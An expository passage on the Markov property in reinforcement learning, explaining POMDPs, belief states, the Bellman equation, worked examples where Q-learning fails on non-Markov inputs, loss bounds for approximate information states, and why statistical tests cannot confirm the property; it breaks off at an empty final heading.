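# The Markov property in reinforcement learning: why it is hard to verify and how observation stacking approximates it

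## States, observations and the Markov property

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that maximizes total reward. Most of its standard algorithms assume that the agent's input is a Markov state, meaning a description of the present so complete that knowing the past would not improve any prediction of what happens next. Real sensors seldom provide such a description. For example, a photograph of a ball in flight shows its position but not its direction. A common remedy is to give the agent several recent observations at once, but it is hard to establish from data whether the combined input is close enough to a Markov state.

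### The agent and its environment

The agent and its environment interact in discrete steps, t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment responds with a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new observation Oₜ₊₁. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore normally belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body, and so does the calculation of the reward.

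A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A good policy earns a high return on average, where the return from step t is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

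The value function then gives each state s the average return of an agent that starts there and follows π from then on:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Most of an algorithm's work is estimating this function. Assigning each state s a single value v(s), regardless of how the agent reached s, is a substantial assumption, which the Markov property justifies.

### The Markov property

The formal statement concerns the next state and the next reward together. In the version of Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards has the property if a single function p exists such that, at every step and for every possible past,

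Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = p(s′, r | Sₜ, Aₜ)

The left side conditions on the full history, and the right side only on the current state and action. Since p does not depend on t, the equation also requires the dynamics to stay the same over time. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, lists that requirement separately as the stationarity assumption, which is useful because the dynamics can change over time without depending on past states and actions.

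The Markov property has to cover the reward as well as the next state. If the agent's input is a blank screen at every step, the current screen predicts the next one perfectly but is useless for predicting reward. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, accordingly require a good summary of the past to be enough to predict both the expected reward and its own next value.

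A decision problem whose state has the Markov property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. In an MDP, some fixed policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the full history, so a learner can ignore the much larger class of history-dependent policies.

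In Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot, the state is the battery's charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. A search that starts on high charge leaves it high with probability α and low otherwise. A search that starts on low charge leaves it low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state has the Markov property because the probabilities of the next charge and reward depend only on the current charge and the action.

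Now disconnect the battery gauge, so that the agent receives the same blank observation at every step. Let α = β = 0.5, and let every completed search bring in two cans, worth 2. A robot fresh from the charger that searches will earn exactly 2. A robot that has already searched once since charging has an even chance of being on low charge, and its expected reward for searching again is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3)) = 0.75

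Observations violate the Markov property if even one pair of histories ends in the same observation and action but has different expected rewards.

If the gaugeless robot starts with a full battery and only ever waits, its charge never changes, and the blank observation satisfies the equation. Szepesvári therefore counts an observation as a Markov state only if the equation holds for every causal way of choosing actions, meaning every way that uses only what the agent has already received and some extra randomness. Whether an observation is a Markov state thus depends only on the environment, while whether a sequence of data is Markov also depends on how the actions were chosen.

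### A property of the description

A ball rolls along a track at one metre per step, and a camera reports its position. If the current reading is 5, the next will be 6 if the previous one was 4, and 4 if the previous one was 6. Position alone is therefore not Markov. Position x and velocity v together are Markov, because the next pair, (x + v, v), depends only on the current pair. Only the description of the ball has changed. Sutton and Barto call the Markov property a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state".

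The same is true of random motion in physics. *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes* (van Kampen, 1998) describes a walker on a line who tends to keep going the same way, continuing with probability p and turning back with probability q. The walker's position is not Markov, because the probabilities for the next step depend on the direction of the last one, but the pair of current and previous positions is. Van Kampen also discusses Brownian motion, the jitter of a small particle under molecular collisions. The particle's position alone is not strictly Markov either, because the particle also has a velocity. When friction is strong, however, collisions scramble the velocity so fast that treating position as Markov is a very good approximation. A description's departure from the Markov property can thus be large or negligible, and which it is may depend on the time scale.

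Adding the previous reading to the current one is the simplest case of a general repair. An order-k process is one that becomes Markov once the last k observations, with the actions between them, are taken together as the state:

Sₜ = (Oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, Aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

An ordinary MDP has order 1. The positions of the ball and van Kampen's walker each have order 2. Shi's definition also includes past rewards in the state, which matters when rewards carry information that the observations do not. Some processes have no finite order. Van Kampen cites polymers, long chain molecules that physicists often model as a random walk. Two parts of the chain cannot occupy the same place, so each new link depends on the positions of all the earlier ones, not just a fixed number of recent ones.

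### Hidden states and aliasing

In many problems the environment has a Markov state that the agent cannot observe. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues add to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The MDP's state is now the hidden state. Their motivating example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot may be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor without being able to tell which.

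That robot suffers from aliasing, which means that hidden states with different best actions or values produce the same input. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building. Two corridors that look identical cause no problem if the best action and the value are the same in both.

When the state and the observation differ, an agent with a memoryless policy, which looks only at the current observation, has to behave identically in places that need different behaviour. Baisero's university lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* uses the example of a small maze in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 patch of squares around it. Any deterministic memoryless policy fails to reach the goal from one of two directions. Choosing at random in the ambiguous squares gets the agent there from both, but inefficiently. With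 memory, a deterministic policy can reach the goal from either side.

A POMDP can have a finite order, in which case a long enough window of observations restores the Markov property. The tiger problem, a standard test case that Shi also uses, has no finite order. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The agent can open a door, for a reward of +10 if the tiger is not behind it and −100 if it is, or listen, for a reward of −1. Listening gives a report of "left" or "right" that is correct 85 per cent of the time. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each report of "right" divides them by the same number. Suppose the agent has heard four reports and the last two were "left" and "right", which cancel. If the first two were both "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and the next report will be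 "left" with probability 0.83. If the first two were both "right", the next report will be "left" with probability only 0.17. The last two reports are the same in both cases, so a window of two is not enough to predict the next one. A window of any fixed length has the same problem, because earlier reports can still change the odds.

### Two states that are always Markov

The surest way to lose nothing is to keep everything. The history is the record of all observations, actions and rewards up to the present:

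Hₜ = (O₀, A₀, R₁, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Rₜ, Oₜ)

The history Hₜ is always a Markov state. The Markov property requires that, given the current state, the rest of the past doesn't matter, and the history already contains the whole past. The next history is Hₜ with Aₜ, Rₜ₊₁ and Oₜ₊₁ appended, so its distribution depends only on Hₜ and Aₜ. The history must include the actions, as Baisero stresses, because they can change parts of the environment that the agent does not see. The robot without a battery gauge, for example, has only its past actions and rewards as evidence of its charge.

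Every theorem about MDPs therefore applies to POMDPs, with histories as the states, but histories are hard to learn from in practice. With four actions and ten possible observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 40, even without counting rewards, and after five steps there are more than 100 million of them. A history also gets longer at every step, so the agent never meets the same one twice within a run and cannot learn its value by averaging over repeated visits. The agent would have to generalise from similar histories, and Baisero doubts that similar histories reliably have similar best actions. In the tiger problem, an agent that hears three reports of "left" in a row is more than 99 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and it should open the right-hand door. If only the first report were "right" instead, the agent would be 85 per cent sure and should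 listen again, because opening that door would lose 6.5 on average.

The belief is a far more compact alternative. It is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, so for a problem with four hidden states it is a list of four numbers, however long the agent has been running. Kaelbling and colleagues give a worked case with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. The agent can try to move east or west, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It starts with probability one third on each ordinary square. It moves east and does not see the goal, and the belief becomes

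(0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450)

A second move east, again with no goal in sight, gives

(0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736)

The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although every observation it has received looked the same. The change comes from Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, then after action a and observation o the new one is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

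The sum uses the old belief and the possible movements to give the probability of reaching each square. The factor O then weights each square by how likely the observation is from there, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. No further detail of the past would improve the estimate of the hidden state, so the belief is a Markov state.

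The formula contains T and O, the rules for how the environment changes state and produces observations, which a learning agent usually does not have. Sinha and Mahajan conclude that the belief therefore cannot be used in model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns values or policies directly from experience without a model of the environment. Using the belief is difficult even with a model, because beliefs are continuous even when there are few hidden states. Murphy calls the exact computation of the belief and its optimal policy "wildly intractable".

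### What to feed the agent

In applications, then, the agent has observations, but the algorithm assumes states. In the course slides *Partial Observability*, Hahsler distinguishes three things that are often conflated: the environment's state, which real applications do not reveal; the observation; and the agent state, which is the internal summary the agent uses to choose its actions. The designer can choose only the agent state. Sinha and Mahajan describe it by an update rule, Zₜ₊₁ = φ(Zₜ, Oₜ₊₁, Aₜ), which combines the existing summary with each new observation and action. Both the belief and a window of the last few observations and actions fit this form. If the summary meets their two conditions, on predicting reward and predicting its own next value, the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest of the history. They point out that a finite window does not meet these conditions in general.

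The designer has to choose what the state includes, and textbook examples present this choice without comment. In Sutton and Barto's robot arm, the state consists of joint angles and joint velocities. Without the velocities, the arm has the same problem as the ball on its track. In their bioreactor, a heated vat of bacteria, the sensor readings are "perhaps filtered and delayed" before they reach the agent. Sutton and Barto describe such choices as currently more art than science. Szepesvári objects to the common practice of calling any observation a state, because the word implies the Markov property, which may not have been checked. An algorithm written for states accepts any list of numbers the programmer passes in, and it runs without an error message even when that list is not Markov.

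## Why the Bellman equation needs a Markov state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. One step in the derivation of this equation relies on the Markov property. An algorithm with a non-Markov input solves an equation of the same form and often reaches a stable solution, but that step may no longer hold, so the solution can be badly wrong about the returns the agent will earn.

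### From the return to the equation

Taking the first reward out of the return leaves a copy of the same sum, starting one step later and shrunk by γ:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Let V\*(h) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn after history h, and let Q\*(h, a) be the highest expected return if the agent first takes action a. An agent that plays optimally from the next step onwards earns V\*(Hₜ₊₁) on average from there, so

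Q\*(h, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV\*(Hₜ₊₁) | Hₜ = h, Aₜ = a]

V\*(h) = maxₐ Q\*(h, a)

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) starts from Bellman equations over histories, which hold in any environment, Markov or not. A learner can make little direct use of them because they assign a separate value to every history.

Now suppose the agent can compute from the history a summary Sₜ that has the Markov property. The best achievable return then depends on the history only through this summary. To see why, take a task of fixed length and work backwards from its end. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so every history has value 0, which is trivially a function of the state. Suppose that the value at step t + 1 is some function v of Sₜ₊₁. Then for a history h that ends in state s,

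Q\*(h, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) | Hₜ = h, Aₜ = a]

= E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]  (Markov property)

The second line replaces an expectation given the whole history with one given only the current state. This is the only step in the derivation that uses the Markov property, and it needs the property to hold for both the reward and the next state. If two histories end in the same s but lead to different expected rewards, the first line has two values, but the second allows only one.

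Since Q\* at step t now depends only on s and a, so does its maximum over actions, and the argument can move back another step. Tasks that never end need one more observation. Cutting such a task off after n steps changes the return by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything beyond step 50 is worth at most 0.05, and the error vanishes as the cut-off moves further away. Writing out the expectation with the function p that describes the environment's dynamics gives the Bellman optimality equation:

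v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv\*(s′)]

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r.

### One solution, and when it is the right one

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns a guess at the value function into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd, because both use the same rewards and the discount shrinks the part that differs. With γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink any initial difference by a factor of nearly 40,000. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates approach it from any bounded starting guess.

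Choosing the maximizing action in each state then gives an optimal policy that no history-dependent policy can beat. For discrete states, this is a theorem in Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, prove the result for more general state spaces and describe it as the basis of existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

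The uniqueness argument relies on the discount, not the Markov property, so an algorithm with a non-Markov input can also settle on a single, stable set of values. Without the Markov property, however, those values are not guaranteed to match the returns of any policy in the real environment.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, shows how this happens. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step it moves the estimate a little way, set by a learning rate η, towards a target:

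Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target consists of the reward just received and the current value estimate for the next state, s′. Using that estimate in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping, and it makes sense only if s′ alone determines the rewards the agent can expect from then on.

### Two rooms that look the same

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, constructed a very small problem in which it does not. There are two rooms and two actions, with these rewards:

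| Action | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 1 |

An agent that could see which room it was in would choose A in room 1 and B in room 2 and earn 1 at every step. With a discount of 0.9, its return would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the rooms look identical, a deterministic memoryless policy must choose the same action every time. Always choosing A earns +1 once if the agent starts in room 1, then −1 at every later step because the agent stays in room 2. Its return is at best 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Always choosing B has the same best return, because the agent gets stuck in room 1.

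Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no reason to hope that performance degrades gracefully as a problem becomes less Markov. They showed that merging just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, but their argument multiplies all the rewards by a large number, which would make any loss large. The loss is more informative as a share of the range of possible returns. The policy loses 18 in a problem where returns can only range from −10 to 10, and the share lost equals γ, so it approaches the whole range as γ approaches 1. But the two rooms are the entire environment, so merging them removes everything the agent needed to know. The example proves that a violation can be disastrous, but it isn't evidence about slight violations.

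An agent that chooses by a fair coin flip earns 0 on average, far better than −8. If it chooses A with probability p, its long-run average reward per step is −(2p − 1)², which is highest at p = 1/2. Randomizing helps here, but it is never necessary in an MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. An agent that can see the room still earns 10 more than one that flips a coin.

Alternating between A and B earns 10 if the first action is right and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if it is wrong. The agent only needs to remember its last action to know which room it is in, because A always leads to room 2 and B to room 1. The last action is therefore a Markov state for this problem, but a stack of past observations is not, however long, because the observations are all the same. With the last action as input, Q-learning finds the correct values for the right and wrong actions, 10 and 8.

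### What Q-learning learns without the last action

Suppose the agent learns from the current observation alone, using data from a policy that chooses A 80 per cent of the time. Because A leads to room 2, the agent spends 80 per cent of its time there. The average rewards in the data are

A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

B: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6

The next observation always looks the same, so both actions have the same future value, 0.9 times the larger of the two estimates. The estimates settle where

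Q(B) = 0.6 + 0.9 × Q(B) = 6

Q(A) = −0.6 + 0.9 × Q(B) = 4.8

Q-learning therefore favors B and predicts a return of 6, but an agent that always chooses B earns −8 at best. B earned high rewards in the data because the agent had usually just chosen A, which had put it in room 2. An agent that always chooses B loses this advantage because it never chooses A first.

Different data lead to different estimates, even though the environment is the same:

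| Share of A in the data | Q(A) | Q(B) | Recommended policy | Its actual return, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 4.8 | always A | −8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | either | −8 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 6 | always B | −8 |
| 95% | 7.2 | 9 | always B | −8 |

The more one-sided the data, the higher the predicted return, while the actual return stays at −8. In an MDP this dependence does not arise. Q-learning there converges to the same values whichever policy collects the data, as long as that policy keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues proved that for a POMDP and a fixed data-collecting policy π, Q-learning converges to the solution of

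Q(x, a) = Σₛ Pπ(s | x, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)]

Here x is an observation and s is a hidden state. When the agent sees x and takes action a, the hidden state is s a fraction Pπ(s | x, a) of the time in the long run. This fraction depends on the policy π. In an MDP, x and s are the same, so the term drops out.

The learned values are correct for a different environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) analyses TD(0), which estimates the value of a fixed policy by bootstrapping after every step. If the long-run averages of the data converge, TD(0) converges to the same limit as it would on an auxiliary MDP built from those averages. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence for Q-learning under similar conditions. In the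 two-room case, the auxiliary MDP has a single state in which A always gives a reward of −0.6 and B always gives 0.6. The best policy in that MDP is to always choose B, which has a return of 6.

Kara finds that when the learner approximates Q with a weighted sum of features instead of a table, convergence is guaranteed only in special cases. The same is true when the inputs are Markov, so the Markov violation does not explain the lack of a general guarantee.

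An agent that acts on its own estimates while learning has the same problem. If it mostly chooses B, it spends most of its time in room 1, where A earns the reward. After enough of this data, A looks better and the agent switches to A. Its data then come mostly from room 2, where B earns the reward.

### Evaluation without choice

Bootstrapping can produce wrong values even when the agent has no decisions to make. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, two observations both lead, with no reward, to the same third observation. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later if the agent started from the first observation, but not if it started from the second. TD(0) assigns these two observations the same value, because its target for both is a reward of 0 plus the value of the third.

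Averaging complete returns would distinguish the two observations, because the definition of a value as an average return does not require the Markov property. The property justifies replacing the rest of the return with an estimate of the next state's value. Algorithms with λ above 0 rely less on that estimate, and in this example they give the first observation the higher value.

Even with complete returns, a good policy can be hard to find. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. It also notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, so the two rooms are not typical.

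### Good policies that learning abandons

Singh and colleagues conjectured that Q-learning would not, in general, find even the best deterministic memoryless policy. Pendrith and McGarity (1997) proved the conjecture in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* with a two-decision problem. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives no reward, and then chooses 0 or 1 again without remembering its first choice. It then receives a reward that depends on both choices.

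| First choice | Second choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy is to choose 1 both times, which a memoryless agent can do, but Q-learning abandons this policy even if it starts with it. Both first choices lead to the same observation with no reward, so their estimates become equal, and the agent ends up making each about half the time. The average reward for the second choice is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for 0 and (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 for 1, so the agent switches to 0. At any discount, it then earns 1 or 0 instead of 2.

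Learning from complete returns fixes this problem. Once the second choice is 1, choosing 1 first gives a return of 2 and choosing 0 first gives −2, so the agent has no reason to change. Pendrith and McGarity proved that when an agent averages complete, undiscounted returns, an optimal memoryless policy is always stable in this sense. Learning may still not reach that policy, because choosing 0 both times is also stable. Changing either choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0 or −2. An MDP has no such traps, since any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing the action in a single state.

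Discounting removes the guarantee even for complete returns. In Pendrith and McGarity's example, two equally likely starting points lead to the same final observation, one in a single step and the other in two, and the agent then chooses action 0 or 1. With γ = 0.9, the problem appears if, for example, action 0 earns 1.05 and action 1 earns nothing after the long route, while action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 2 after the short route. At the final observation, action 0 looks better, with an average reward of 1.025 against 1. From the start, however, rewards are multiplied by 0.81 on the long route and 0.9 on the short one, so the expected return is 0.875 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1. The learner's average at the final observation weights both routes equally, but the return it is supposed to maximize gives the short route more weight. In an MDP this conflict cannot arise, because a state's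 best action doesn't depend on the route taken to reach it.

Singh and colleagues found it similarly difficult to define an optimal memoryless policy. In an MDP, one policy maximizes the value of every state at once. They described a problem with four hidden states and three observations in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another. They recommended maximizing the average reward per step instead of the discounted return. Pendrith and McGarity kept the discounted return but measured it from the start of the task, which gives a single number to maximize.

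### Non-Markov inputs that do no harm

The Markov property is sufficient but not necessary for Q-learning to find optimal values. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) replaces it with the weaker condition that Q\*(h, a) = Q\*(h′, a) for every action a whenever two histories h and h′ produce the same input. The probabilities of the next input and reward may still depend on the whole history.

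Their proof adapts the usual one for MDPs, where every Q-learning update moves the estimates, on average, according to a single fixed procedure like the one described earlier. Here the procedure differs from one history to the next, but under their condition all the procedures have the same solution, Q\*, and each shrinks the distance to it by the same factor γ. So neither the order in which the agent encounters the procedures nor the policy that collects the data matters, as long as the policy keeps trying every action in every input.

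One of their examples has four hidden states, which the input merges into two groups, and only one available action. With γ = 0.9, the first group contains these two states:

- State 10 pays 0 and always leads to the second group.
- State 00 pays 0.237 and leads to either group with equal probability.

The input is not Markov, because the chance of moving to the second group is 1 from one state and 0.5 from the other. But the values of the groups are 4.737 and 5.263, and the two states come out equal:

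State 10: 0 + 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737

State 00: 0.237 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4.737 + 0.5 × 5.263) = 4.737

The larger reward of state 00 exactly offsets its lower expected future return, and Q-learning converged to the correct values in Majeed and Hutter's simulations. In their other example, the environment accepts the right key with probability p, which depends on how many keys it has accepted so far. The reward for pressing the right key in the starting state is 3 − γ − 2γp, and the expected discounted future return is γ(1 + 2p), so the total is 3 whatever p is.

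Majeed and Hutter chose these rewards so that the differences cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence outside constructed examples. Look-alike corridors in which every action has the same value are a more natural case. The condition is also hard to check in advance because it depends on the optimal values the agent is trying to learn.

Majeed and Hutter call their condition necessary and sufficient for convergence, by which they mean convergence to the optimal values. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' proof that Q-learning converges on POMDPs in general, because that proof shows only that the estimates settle, not that they settle on the optimal values. If two histories share an input but have different optimal values, a table indexed by that input cannot hold both. In the two rooms, action A is worth 10 in one and 8 in the other, so its estimate settles but cannot be right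 in both.

### Small violations and bounded losses

Between a harmless violation and a disastrous one, the useful quantity is how much the agent can lose. Subramanian and colleagues provide a bound. Their agent uses a summary Z of the history, a model r̂(z, a) of the expected reward and a model P̂(z, a) of the probabilities of the next summary. They call the summary an approximate information state if, for every history and action,

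- the model's expected reward is within ε of the true expected reward given the full history, and
- the model's distribution of the next summary is within δ of the true distribution given the full history.

If both ε and δ are 0, the summary is a Markov state for the purposes of the Bellman equation. Otherwise, solving the Bellman equation with the two models gives a value function V̂ that differs from the true optimal value of any history by at most

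α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

The resulting policy earns at most 2α less than the best history-dependent policy.

The numerator is the error that a single step can introduce. It is the sum of the reward error ε and γρδ, the discounted error from mispredicting the next summary. The factor ρ measures how much the value function can magnify an error in the probabilities, and it depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values in V̂, so confusing two summaries matters little when all values are similar. We divide by 1 − γ because each step's error also includes the discounted error of the next, so that α = ε + γρδ + γα. The bound on the policy's loss is 2α because the models can underestimate the value of the best action by α and overestimate that of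 a worse one by the same amount.

With this distance, and with rewards that span a range of width w, the loss is at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + γδw/(1 − γ)²

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so w = 2, and both errors are 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2, a tenth of the range between the worst and best possible returns. With γ = 0.99, it is 2 + 198 = 200, which is the entire range, so the bound guarantees nothing. The comparable earlier bound for merging states in an MDP was weaker. It grew with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), while this one grows with the square.

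The loss can equal the bound. In the two-room problem with a blank observation, the best reward model predicts 0 for both actions, so ε = 1. The next observation is always the same, so δ = 0. That gives α = 10 and a maximum loss of 20. Both actions therefore have the same value under the model, which makes always choosing A an optimal policy. An agent in room 2 that follows this policy earns −10 instead of 10, a loss of 20.

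The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In Majeed and Hutter's four-state example, a model that averages the merged states has a reward error of 0.118 and a distance of 0.5 between the true and modelled distributions, and ρ is 0.263. The formula gives α = (0.118 + 0.9 × 0.263 × 0.5)/0.1 = 2.37, but the model's values are exactly right. The reward and prediction errors each contribute 0.118 per step with opposite signs, so they cancel, but the bound adds them.

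Neither condition requires the summary to predict everything the agent will see. Subramanian and colleagues describe an MDP whose state has two independent parts, with rewards that depend only on the first. The first part alone is a perfect summary, although it doesn't help predict the second part of the next observation. A test of whether the past helps predict the next observation can therefore detect dependence that the agent can ignore without losing any reward.

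The errors ε and δ are also worst cases over all histories and actions, however rare. If the agent's summary is accurate after nearly every history but wrong by 1 about the reward after one rare history, ε is 1, and the bound is as large as in the two-room problem.

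## Why data cannot confirm the Markov property

A designer who knew ε and δ for an agent's input could work out how much performance the agent might lose because the input is not Markov. But both numbers are worst cases over every possible history, and the designer has only a finite record of some of them. The designer can use that record to show that the input is not Markov, but never to confirm that it is. Collecting more data removes only some of the reasons for this limit.

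### Rejecting is easier than confirming

Statistical tests of the Markov property assume that it holds and reject that hypothesis when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The level of a test, usually set at 5 per cent, is its largest probability of rejecting when the property holds. Its power against a given violation is the probability of rejecting when that violation is present.

Rejecting the Markov property is good evidence of a violation if the test's level is low, because such a test seldom rejects the property when it holds. A failure to reject is informative only if the test has high power. Suppose observations are 0 or 1. Given the current observation and action, the next observation is 1 with probability 0.50 if the previous one was 0, and 0.52 if it was 1. With 1,000 examples of each case, a standard comparison of the two proportions detects the difference about 15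 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 9,800 examples of each case.

Enough data can at least limit the size of this particular violation. If the 9,800 examples of each case show no difference, the true difference is probably below 0.014, and the loss bound requires only a small δ. But this result covers only one earlier observation, and the Markov property concerns all of them. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) splits the property into a sequence of conditions, one for every lag. In Shi's version for reinforcement learning, the observation at step t + q must be independent of the observation and action at step t, given everything in between, for every q above 1. A dataset of 20-step episodes therefore cannot test the condition for a lag of 50.

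Rare histories cause a similar problem. If a robot behaves differently after a fault that occurs in one episode out of a thousand, a dataset of 1,000 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the fault. A 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once requires about 3,000 episodes, and a single example is rarely enough to establish a pattern.

People treat a failure to reject as confirmation because they have to choose some input. Shi and colleagues test a window of one observation, then two, and so on, and conclude that the process has order k if k is the length of the first window their test does not reject. This is a sensible way to choose a window, but the conclusion about the process depends on the test's power at that window.

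### The Shah–Peters theorem

If observations take only a few values, a test with enough data is very likely to detect any fixed violation of the Markov property at a given lag. More data doesn't guarantee this when observations are continuous measurements, such as positions or temperatures.

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not improve the prediction of Y. For the Markov property, Z is the current observation and action, X is an earlier observation and Y is the next observation. In an environment where every episode consists of three observations, X, Z and Y in that order, the property holds exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. A general test of the Markov property must therefore also work as a test of conditional independence.

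Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful general test of conditional independence exists for continuous variables. At any sample size, if a test rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are not. A test with a 5 per cent level therefore detects any violation, however large, at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty.

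Independence is much easier to test than conditional independence given Z. If X and Y are independent, shuffling the X values among the data points doesn't change the distribution of the data, so a researcher can compare the real data with many shuffled copies. Testing conditional independence this way would require shuffling only among points with the same Z. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that no value of a continuous Z appears twice, so no points could be shuffled with each other.

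The proof uses this gap to derive the impossibility result. In the example of the ball on its track, the camera's readings are not Markov because they give only the current position. Suppose a second camera adds the digits of the previous reading to the current one, starting at the twentieth decimal place. If the first camera's last two readings were 4.2 and 5.2, the second camera reports 5.2 with the digits 42 starting at that place. Its current reading contains the previous one, so the previous one adds nothing, and its readings are Markov. The two cameras' data differ by less than a billionth of a billionth, so a test that doesn't examine those decimals will reject both equally often. It may reject the second camera's readings only 5 per cent of the time, so it can't reject the first camera's more often than that.

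A test could examine the twentieth decimal place, but there are endless other ways to hide the digits. Shah and Peters show that for any given test, at least one of them works. They need this step because some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. A researcher who knew where the digits were hidden could find them, but no single test can guard against every hiding place and still detect violations.

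The theorem assumes independent data points, which separate episodes provide but the steps of one long run do not. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (Bodik and Pasche, 2024) proves a time-series counterpart for the closely related claim that the past of one series does not help predict another, given the rest of the record. The proof embeds the independent-data problem in the one-step transition of a stationary process.

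Shah and Peters note that the theorem needs Z to be continuous. If Z takes only two values, a researcher can test for ordinary independence among the data points that share each value. According to Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, the difficulty of the test depends on how likely the same value of Z is to recur. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. If all were equally likely, their bound implies that with a million data points, a test with a level of 5 per cent that is valid for every discrete Z would have at most 6.4 per cent power. Real images are far more repetitive, but the example shows that storing observations as digital numbers does not avoid the problem.

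### Assumptions that make testing possible

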